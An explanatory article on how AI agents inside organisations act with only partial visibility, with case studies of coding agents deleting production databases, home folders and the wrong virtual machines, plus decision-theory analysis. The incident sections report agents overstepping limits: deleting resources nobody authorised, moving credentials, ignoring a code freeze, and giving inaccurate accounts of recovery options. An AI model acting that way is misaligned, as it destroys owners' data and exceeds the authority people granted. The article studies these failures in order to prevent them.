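# Teaching AI agents to allow for what they cannot see in an organisation

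## What does an agent inside an organisation see, and what is operational humility?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. Companies now give agents work on incident reports, staff records, equipment and internal help pages. An agent in such a job sees only a small part of the organisation. Other people, programs and automatic rules are at work where it cannot see them, and companies have already lost real data because an agent treated the part it saw as the whole. Operational humility means acting in a way that allows for the facts, rules and people the agent cannot see.

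### The agent and its surroundings

Unlike ordinary automation, an agent does not follow steps written out in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In its example, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. The submission fails because the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know what the cap is or which other rules might apply, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

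A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and checks. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, gives the fullest definition, in which the harness mediates between the model's output and external action, maintains state between model calls, constrains the choice of actions, and keeps memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, databases and other systems in which the agent acts, and from the platform, which is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools as a separate component. Liu's wider sense is more useful for questions about what an agent can see, because the harness assembles the text that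 enters the model at every step.

After each action the agent gets back a tool response. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test environment on ServiceNow, a widely used system for running a company's IT department, and in it a tool response is just the immediate output of the call: a success message, an error code, or the record that the agent fetched. The state is everything about the environment that matters at that moment, seen or unseen. Gupta and colleagues define it as the whole database,

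s_t = R_1(t) ∪ R_2(t) ∪ … ∪ R_N(t),

where R_i(t) is the set of all records in table i at time t, and N in a real company may run to thousands. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, a study from Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, draw the boundary wider still and include the contents of millions of files, the configuration of services and the system logs.

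No agent observes all of that. This is usually called partial observability, because the agent's observations do not reveal the whole state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally describes the agent as choosing its next action based on its history, the sequence of its observations, actions and rewards so far. Two companies can be in different states and still give an agent the same history. The agent will then behave the same way in both, even if the action is harmless in one and ruinous in the other.

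### Why the view is so narrow

Size alone would rule out a complete view, but several other things narrow it further.

Permissions are the most deliberate limit on what an agent sees. Liu recommends least privilege, the security principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it can also hide the records that would show who else depends on what the agent is about to change. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about audit logs, which list every changed field with its old and new value and would expose most side effects (changes beyond the one the agent intended). Reading these logs is slow and expensive, and often requires more access than the agent has.

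A model can also take in only so much text at once, so harnesses compact the history of a long task. They clear out old tool results first, then have a model summarise what remains. They also cut very large outputs down to a preview and save the full version to disk. Liu found these practices across independently built systems. They are sensible, since one huge directory listing can crowd out everything else. But an agent may lose a fact it has already seen, or mistake the preview of a list for the full list.

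Tool responses also leave out some effects of an agent's actions. The ServiceNow installation that Gupta and colleagues used contains 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which react to changes in the data without notifying the agent. In one of their examples, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Each assignment looks compliant because the employee's clearance level is high enough for both items. But a hidden workflow lowers an employee's clearance by one level when that employee holds more than three items. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that now requires a higher clearance than the employee has. The agent sees only two success messages, which correctly report the assignments but don't mention the later changes.

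Colleagues and other programs also change the workspace while the agent works. Li and colleagues in the Microsoft study describe this problem when several trial runs of an agent share one live workspace. If one run deletes a file, every other run that needs the file finds it gone. A payroll program or a person in another office can cause the same problem, so what the agent read ten minutes ago may be out of date.

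Sometimes an agent could easily get the information it is missing but has no reason to look for it. Ferrazzi (2026), in *We Interviewed A.I. Agents. They Nailed Your Co-Workers’ Worst Habits*, describes asking an agent to summarise the latest coaching conversation with a client and flag the follow-ups. The agent's answer looked right at first, but there were three recorded conversations, two versions of the notes, and an email thread in which the client's most important problem had come up.

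### Facts, rules and authority

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to free up storage because the company's cloud account is nearly full. The agent lists the storage volumes, which are virtual disks that machines can attach. One large volume looks idle. No machine has it attached, the activity log contains no reads or writes for the past thirty days, and the owner field is blank. The agent has a tool that deletes volumes, and calling it will probably return a success message.

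The agent here lacks information about facts, rules, and people and their authority. It doesn't know whether the volume is in use, because thirty days without activity are equally consistent with an abandoned disk and one that the accounts department reads once a quarter. It doesn't know what the system does with a deleted volume. The system might keep the contents for a week in case of mistakes, or it might destroy the volume's backups as well. The agent also doesn't know whether somebody relies on the volume, or whether the engineer who asked for more space has the right to decide on that person's behalf.

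Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a similar list from the engineering side in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. They say the safety of an action depends on the state of the records, the user's permissions and any approval that must come first. They write the company's policy as a function P(s_t, a_t), which equals 1 if action a_t satisfies the policy in state s_t and 0 otherwise. Because the result depends on the state as well as the action, a deletion allowed on Monday can be forbidden on Tuesday, and the agent cannot tell from the command alone whether the deletion is allowed.

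The three kinds of unknown call for different remedies. A query can often settle a fact. To learn what the system does when the volume is deleted, the agent needs documentation or a trial on a copy that nobody uses, because the volume's records won't show it. Research cannot give the agent authority. Anthropic draws a related distinction between gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In an organisation, even the user may lack the necessary authority. The engineer can explain what they meant by "free storage", but cannot consent for the accounts department.

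One gap in an agent's knowledge can also lead to another. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an agent assigns an asset to an employee called Alice, and a hidden rule changes the asset's priority. Company policy now forbids a transfer that looked acceptable before. Because the agent doesn't know about the rule, it has the wrong priority for the asset and will break the policy if it makes the transfer.

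### What operational humility is

The phrase has no settled technical meaning, and neighbouring phrases already carry other ones. DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020), a software vendor's blog post, uses "Humble AI" for a feature that detects when a prediction may be unsure and then falls back on a safe default, overrides an outlying value or withholds the prediction. For an agent that acts, a more useful definition is about conduct. An agent shows operational humility when it

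- does not read silence as absence,
- looks before it acts,
- prefers steps that it or someone else can undo,
- asks when the answer would change what it does, and
- reports what it did not check.

Silence, in this sense, covers a blank field, an empty search result and the lack of an error message. Gao and colleagues warn that a field missing from a tool response may still exist and may have changed, and that a successful response does not necessarily confirm the resulting state. The blank owner field on the idle volume shows only that nobody filled it in, so the volume may still have an owner.

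Looking first usually carries little risk, because an agent can read without altering anything. The system in the Microsoft study predicts the result of a proposed action by querying the live environment through read-only tools, using each result to choose the next query. Li and colleagues also prove how many reads this can save. Suppose the information the agent needs is at the end of a chain of D lookups, and each item points to one of K possible next items. An agent that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least (1 − δ − 1/β)K^D, where δ is the error it will tolerate and β is the length in bits of the information it seeks. With ten candidates at each of three steps, a tolerated error of 10 per cent and ten bits to find, the first agent needs at most 4 reads and the second at least 800. The proof assumes that every item points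 to the next one. On the idle volume, the obvious first pointer is the owner field, which is blank, so the agent may have to find another starting point or ask a person.

Even a thorough check can miss something, so steps that can be undone are preferable. Liu asks institutions to make state-changing actions interruptible, resumable and reversible. In the storage case, the agent could copy the volume to cheaper storage, block access to the original for a few weeks, and delete it only if nobody complains. System administrators call this a scream test. It frees the space later than the engineer might like. The agent also has to know the rules, because a backup is no use if it is deleted along with the original.

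An agent should ask a question only when the answer could change what it does. If it would delete the volume whatever the engineer replied, asking only wastes the engineer's time. But if hearing "accounts might use that one" would stop the deletion, the agent should ask, preferably by going to the accounts department.

Reporting comes last and takes almost no effort. "Deleted one idle volume" is true, but a better report adds that the agent looked at thirty days of activity, did not check the scheduled jobs and never found an owner. Someone who knows about the quarterly accounts can then object while a copy still exists. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, likewise lists ways to limit the harm from errors, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need for their own decisions.

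This behaviour can come from the model or from the harness. A model may check because it was trained to, or the harness may force the check. In the system that Gao and colleagues built, for example, code examines every proposed action and can allow it, require more evidence or block it.

### Calibration, obedience and timidity

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is valuable in answering factual questions and can help an agent be humble, but it does not determine what the agent should do. An agent could be 95 per cent sure of each volume it marks as idle, and right about exactly 95 per cent of them. It would be perfectly calibrated, but if it deleted them all without a backup, one in twenty of the volumes it destroyed would have been in use.

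Obeying the request does not settle the matter either, because an assistant can cause harm by simply following instructions. The Model Spec recognises this, though in the context of requests for dangerous help. The request to free storage is innocent, and the risk comes from the details it leaves out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent is expected to fill in such details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. However, humility does not entitle an agent to overrule people. If the person with authority over the volume knows what is on it and wants it deleted, the agent has no unseen owner to protect.

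Timidity is the trait most likely to be mistaken for operational humility, because a timid agent also asks questions and holds back. Anthropic observes that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Gao and colleagues distinguish timidity from humility in their scoring. They count a run as complete if the agent reaches the goal or correctly identifies that it cannot complete the task safely, so a refusal earns credit only when the task really is infeasible. An agent that leaves every volume alone because any of them might matter has learned nothing about them, and the account is still nearly full.

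## What happens when an agent takes its slice for the whole?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents destroyed a good deal of data that their users wanted to keep. In five well-documented cases, the agent could see only a small part of a system, and most of what made its action harmful lay outside that part. The account of each case covers what the agent saw, what it assumed, what it could not see, which check would have revealed this, and what the owner lost. Here, "assumed" means that the agent acted as though something were true, whatever went on inside the model.

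### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which lets customers write software in a web browser. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. By his account on X, the agent later explained that it had run some database queries and got empty results. It had then run a command that alters a database's structure, as if the database were empty.

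The database was full of records, and the agent was working on live data because Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one. Counting the rows in the main tables would have exposed the mistake, and the freeze was reason enough to ask Lemkin first. The command wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got the data back.

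### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of the incident the day after it happened, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try things out before customers see them, when it found a mismatched credential. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

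Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could delete a volume. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level available. Both accounts can be true, because a token created for a small purpose can still have access to the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was to blame for that. According to Crane, nobody could limit a Railway token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious.

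The agent acted as though deleting a staging volume could affect only staging, but the volume held production data, the live records the rental firms depended on. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume. Deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once, whereas a person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

The agent could have learned much of this beforehand. Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Eleven days earlier, a customer had reported on Railway's help forum that they had deleted the wrong volume (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the API's delete command is immediate and permanent, and pointed to the documentation. The agent could have checked which environments shared the volume's ID to find out whether production used it. It could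 also have asked Crane, who had never requested a deletion.

The nine-second deletion caused more than 30 hours of disruption. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the whole database, so the well-known account, in which an agent destroyed a company's data and every backup, describes only how things looked that weekend. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

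### Three virtual machines, July 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the GPT-5.6 family of models, describes a case from inside the company. A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for their names in one namespace, a section of the system with its own list of names, and did not find them. It turned to machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, as if they were acceptable substitutes or the user had got the names wrong.

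The agent could not see whether the named machines were in another namespace, or whether anybody needed the ones it had picked instead. Searching more widely might have answered the first question, and asking the user would have answered both. The substitute machines had active processes, a sign that they were in use, but the agent killed those processes. It also force-removed worktrees, the folders in which programmers keep changes in progress. The agent later acknowledged that it might have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

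OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour to overeagerness and to an overly permissive reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The user had no reason to think of deleting machines 5, 6 and 7, so did not prohibit it. People's instructions leave out nearly everything they do not want done, so an agent that reads each omission as consent will treat almost any action as allowed.

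### The home folder, July 2026

In the middle of the same month, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had erased their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the most common cause in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent tried to define a temporary folder by overriding $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder. It then deleted the folder that $HOME pointed to, as though it were the temporary one.

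The variable still referred to the user's own files. This can happen when an override applies to only one command and lapses without a message before the next one runs. Printing the variable before the deletion would have shown the real path. Sottiaux added that the deletions mostly occurred when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off the sandbox, which limits what a program can touch.

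Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reports that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Two other complaints that Ticong describes do not obviously involve $HOME. Joey Kudish's agent finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not asked for. It gave a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent working under it, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups. Bruno Lemos's agent ran destructive tests against a live database and cleared its tables.

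The problem predates GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 describes asking it to clean up one project folder and losing 700 gigabytes from across the drive.

### A live database in a disposable role, July 2026

The last case involves a personal website. The most detailed account is *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* by Antipov (2026), a Russian security journalist. The site's developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent had the database's address and a folder of migrations, the recorded steps that build the structure. It ran a comparison command from Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases. This command can use a shadow database, a scratch copy on which Prisma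 replays the migrations, and the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

Prisma empties a shadow database before it begins. This is normal, but the command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a spare one, or it may have known the database was live but not what Prisma would do to it. Comparing the database's address with the website's settings would have caught the first mistake, and reading Prisma's documentation would have corrected the second.

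The site lost all 22 of its tables, with data including almost 130 software tool records, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. The rebuilt structure lacked two tables because the migrations folder was out of date. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site. To its credit, the agent reported within minutes that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

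Four days before the incident, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had reported no new concerning alignment properties. The incident is compatible with that finding, because an agent without bad aims can still wipe a database if it does not know what a parameter does.

### Which facts, rules and permissions were missing

The $HOME deletions and the loss at Replit each resulted from a missing fact. In the first case it was which folder a name referred to, and in the second it was that the database contained data. A single read-only command would have supplied either fact. Claude Opus 5 may instead have lacked a rule about what Prisma does to a shadow database, which no query of the website's tables would have revealed. The PocketOS agent lacked both a fact and a rule. It did not know that production used the volume, or that Railway would delete the volume immediately, along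 with the backups.

In most of the cases, the agents lacked the authority to act but treated their technical ability to do so as permission. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete a volume, nobody had offered machines 5, 6 and 7, and Kudish had not wanted a cleanup.

In another of OpenAI's examples, the central problem was authority. A job could not read its cloud files, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of credentials, copied what it found to the machine running the job and relaunched the job. The user had asked the agent to keep the work running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

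Replit fits this scheme less well because Lemkin's freeze was among the agent's instructions, so part of the failure was that the agent disregarded something it could see. At PocketOS, the visible rule was narrower than most retellings suggest. As the agent quoted it, the rule forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A deletion request to a hosting company is not a git command, so an agent that treats anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed could delete the volume and stay within the letter of the rule. Any sensible colleague would see that a ban on overwriting code is also a reason not to erase the company's database, but the agent has to make that inference itself because nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.

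Before a disaster, an agent has hundreds of things it could look up and can't tell which one will matter, even though every check looks quick in hindsight. This is less of a problem for deletions than for most other actions. A coding task may involve hundreds of reads but only a few deletions, so an agent has time to check what each deletion will affect.

### How reliable the accounts are

Apart from the virtual machines, each of these cases became public through a user's post online. Such posts spread when they are dramatic. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane's post gathered more than 6.8 million views in five days. Nobody has a reason to post about an agent that checks a path and carries on. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing losses, so public reports can miss real failures as well as exaggerate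 known ones.

Retelling an incident adds mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operated Cursor, but Cursor was another company's product running on Anthropic's model. Such mistakes also get into incident databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Another entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, describes users affected globally, whereas Sottiaux spoke of a handful of reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) collects three reports of the Opus 5 wipe. All three appear to go back to a single Reddit post, and one dates the wipe to early August,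 although Antipov had written about it before then.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives the largest count, 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits from an alarming number. The number may still be right, but it cannot be turned into a failure rate without the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period. The count also depends on how damage is defined. PocketOS suffered a serious outage but in the end did not permanently lose its database, so it would belong in a count of outages but not in a count of permanent losses.

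The people closest to the incidents also have their own interests. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab stresses that an agent's interpretation of a task can drift, and recommends Railway's own tools for agents. Madden (2026) writes for the makers of Prisma, in a series about their next product. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* calls such disasters failures of tools rather than of agents. How much to rely on permissions and backups is a separate question. Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the same deletion command, which is better evidence of what happened at PocketOS than either's view of who was to blame.

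The agents' confessions are the weakest evidence of why they acted. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. A language model can write such an explanation without any record of what produced the command, because the conversation by then contained the rules, the command and an account of the damage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to be wary of details from the chatbot. The Replit agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work, which Lemkin could test. A confession is more useful as a list of skipped checks, because an engineer can compare it with the log.

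Ignorance may not fully explain such failures either. Anthropic found that another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If something similar happened at PocketOS, better information alone might not have saved the database.

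### How often it happens

Developers' tests give failure rates, but for situations they designed to be difficult. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, includes results from a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model involved at PocketOS) failed 8.2 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8 per cent of the time.

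OpenAI plants a user's changes in an agent's workspace and tests whether the agent can do its task without overwriting them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting the changes in 88 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83 per cent, while the smaller models Terra and Luna did so in 81 and 73 per cent. When OpenAI also required a correct result, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 44 per cent. OpenAI had used extra cautionary prompts with earlier models and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, which may partly explain why GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting more often.

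A model that falls into 8 per cent of the traps in a test does not destroy data in 8 per cent of its ordinary jobs. To get closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue them, with another model simulating the tool responses. A monitor then graded the continuations from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. That level covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When Sol was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI also showed an increase of similar size.

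Sottiaux said the file deletions happened "extremely rarely", in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. OpenAI has since added safety training against them, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Complaints have continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in costs, though a single complaint doesn't show how common such failures are.

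Anthropic reports that one class of unwanted behaviour, aimed at completing the user's task, appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions from Claude Mythos 5.1. A completion is one stretch of model output, and a long task can involve many. If a company's agents produced 100,000 completions a day, a rate just below 0.01 per cent would mean nearly ten such events daily. Most might be trivial, but at PocketOS a single request cut rental firms off from their bookings.

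## How can an agent weigh what it has not observed?

An agent that sees only part of a system can still assign a probability to each possible state of the rest. Decision theory has exact rules for updating those probabilities as evidence comes in and for choosing an action based on them. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Early work on it includes Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) later connected this work to planning in AI.

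### States, actions and observations

An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions the agent can take
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In this simpler process, the agent always knows the present state. A POMDP doesn't assume the agent knows the state, and it adds two parts. Ω is the set of observations the agent might make, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

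Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A very small POMDP is enough to model the idle storage volume that an engineer's agent was considering deleting. The states are "in use" and "unused". The agent can check for signs of use, block access to the volume, delete it or leave it alone. A check either finds a sign of use or finds none, and O holds the check's error rates.

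The framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. A robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Blocking access to a volume changes the system and also shows who was relying on the volume.

### Updating a belief

A belief state b gives each state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

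b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance that the action led to s′, before the agent looks at the result. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the overall chance of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it most likely started on square 1 or 4. The probabilities that it is now on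 each of the four squares are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though it has seen only identical squares.

### Why the belief is all the agent needs to remember

An agent on a long task may have made hundreds of observations. Kaelbling and colleagues, citing Åström, explain that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for all of them, so the agent could learn nothing more about the present state from the full history. This is because the update formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so whatever an earlier observation revealed about the present is already in b. Two agents with different histories but the same belief should therefore act the same way.

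This gives a standard for the summaries that a harness makes when a task outgrows the model's context. A summary can leave out every log line without losing anything that matters, as long as it keeps the probabilities. If the agent's evidence supported only "the volume is probably idle", a summary that drops "probably" does not meet the standard.

Kaelbling and colleagues consider a simpler scheme, in which the agent remembers only the most probable state and acts as though it were true. They reject it because a lost agent should sometimes stop and read a map, and an agent that keeps only its best guess can't tell that it is lost. The example of the idle volume shows how much harm the simpler scheme can do.

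### Pricing the deletion

Suppose that deleting an unused volume is worth 1, deleting one in use loses 500, and leaving the volume alone is worth 0. The unit could be the price of a year's storage. Because the volume looks idle, the agent puts the chance of use at only 5 per cent. The most probable state, by a long way, is "unused". But the expected value of deleting at once is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 500 = −24.05

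If p is the chance of use, deletion is worth 1 − 501p, which is positive only when p is below 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give the general formula in a paper on medical diagnosis. A decision maker should act only if the probability that the action is right exceeds

p* = C / (C + B)

where C is what acting costs if it is wrong and B is what it gains if it is right. With C = 500 and B = 1, the agent must be 99.8 per cent sure that the volume is unused.

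How sure the agent must be depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a working backup cut the loss from 500 to 5, the agent would need to be only 83 per cent sure, and it could delete the volume immediately on the evidence it already has. A working backup can therefore help the agent more than a lot of investigation.

### What a check is worth

The agent could also run a check, such as searching the company's scheduled jobs for the volume's name. The check costs 0.1. It finds a sign of use for 90 per cent of volumes in use and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the rest.

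Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the volume is unused. A clean result has a probability of 0.95 if the volume is unused and 0.10 if it is in use, so each clean result multiplies the odds by 9.5. One clean check raises them to about 180 to 1, which leaves a 0.55 per cent chance that the volume is in use. Deletion requires odds of 500 to 1, so the agent should still leave the volume alone. A second, independent clean check raises the odds to about 1,715 to 1, a 0.06 per cent chance of use, and the agent can then delete the volume.

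The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by checking before it acts. Heckerman and colleagues describe it as the most that a decision maker would pay to see the result, and note that it is zero when no result could change the decision. A single check of the volume has no value for this reason. The agent will not delete the volume after either a sign of use or a clean result, so checking only loses it 0.1.

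Using two checks does make the plan worthwhile, with an expected value of about 0.42. The chance that the volume is unused and passes both checks is 0.857, which adds 0.857 to the expected value. The chance that it is in use and passes both is 0.0005. With a loss of 500, this subtracts 0.25. The agent runs the second check only if the first is clean, so checking subtracts another 0.19 on average.

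An agent that judges each check by itself would never discover this plan, because it would stop when it saw that the first check was not worth its cost. Heckerman and colleagues call such an analysis myopic. Weighing every possible sequence of tests takes too long, so they suggest that the agent rank the tests by their individual value after costs, then calculate the value of doing the best one, the best two, the best three and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the agent runs the first test and repeats the calculation. They also mention a 1968 study of congenital heart disease in which a myopic program diagnosed almost as accurately. Myopic analysis does the most harm where no single result is strong enough to cross the threshold, which is common when the possible loss is very large.

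Some useful checks reveal nothing about the volume itself. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes an artificial diagnosis problem in which each disease test is informative only in a certain context. A test of the context carries no information about the disease, so a policy that always picks the most informative next test will never choose it, but one that looks two tests ahead will, because knowing the context shows which disease test to run. In the storage case, the agent might first look up whether the activity log records reads by backup programs. The answer determines how strongly an empty log suggests that nobody uses the volume.

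The value of checking also has a limit. An agent that knew the truth would delete the volume in the 95 per cent of cases where it is unused and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 0.95. If someone in the accounts department is sure to know, asking them is worthwhile as long as the drawbacks of asking amount to less than 0.95.

### Two checks that read the same log

Suppose the agent lists recent activity on the volume, finds none, and then runs a usage report that also comes back empty. If both tools read the same log, anything that would keep a quarterly job out of the listing would also keep it out of the report. The second result was certain once the agent had the first, so the agent should multiply the odds by 1, which leaves the chance of use at 0.55 per cent.

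An agent that treats the results of the two checks as independent will believe the chance is 0.06 per cent and delete. It expects to gain 0.42, but the plan's true value is −1.79. Even if the second check repeats the first in only one case out of five and is independent in the rest, the plan's value is slightly negative.

Heckerman and colleagues deal with this by grouping pieces of evidence that depend on each other and treating each group as a single variable. Their method can then add up the evidence from the groups as if each were a separate test. For an agent, the practical difficulty is finding out which tools share a source. A dashboard, a command-line tool and a colleague's summary can look like three independent pieces of evidence when they all come from one table. A search of scheduled jobs and a question to the accounts department are more likely to fail for different reasons,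 but both would miss a job that somebody set up privately and told no one about.

### What a reversible step is worth

The agent can also run a scream test, blocking access to the volume and deleting it only if nobody complains. Suppose this costs 0.2 in delay and effort, and that a brief interruption loses 5 if somebody was using the volume. Assume for now that any user will complain in time. The plan is worth

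0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.50

which is better than two independent checks, and the agent does not have to work out whether its sources overlap.

Economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry in the same year, examined decisions that nobody can reverse. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument with a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now or later, but cannot restore. The later benefits depend on an unknown θ, such as the usefulness of a plant that grows there. Let B₁(0) be the benefit of preserving the land in the first period, and let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits of undeveloped and developed land. If the planner waits and will learn θ before choosing again, the value is

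B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the planner waits but learns nothing, it is

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. The option value is the first quantity minus the second. It can't be negative, because a planner who can choose separately for each θ does at least as well as one who must make a single choice for all of them. Developing now is worth the same either way, since it leaves nothing to decide later. The prospect of learning can therefore only strengthen the case for waiting.

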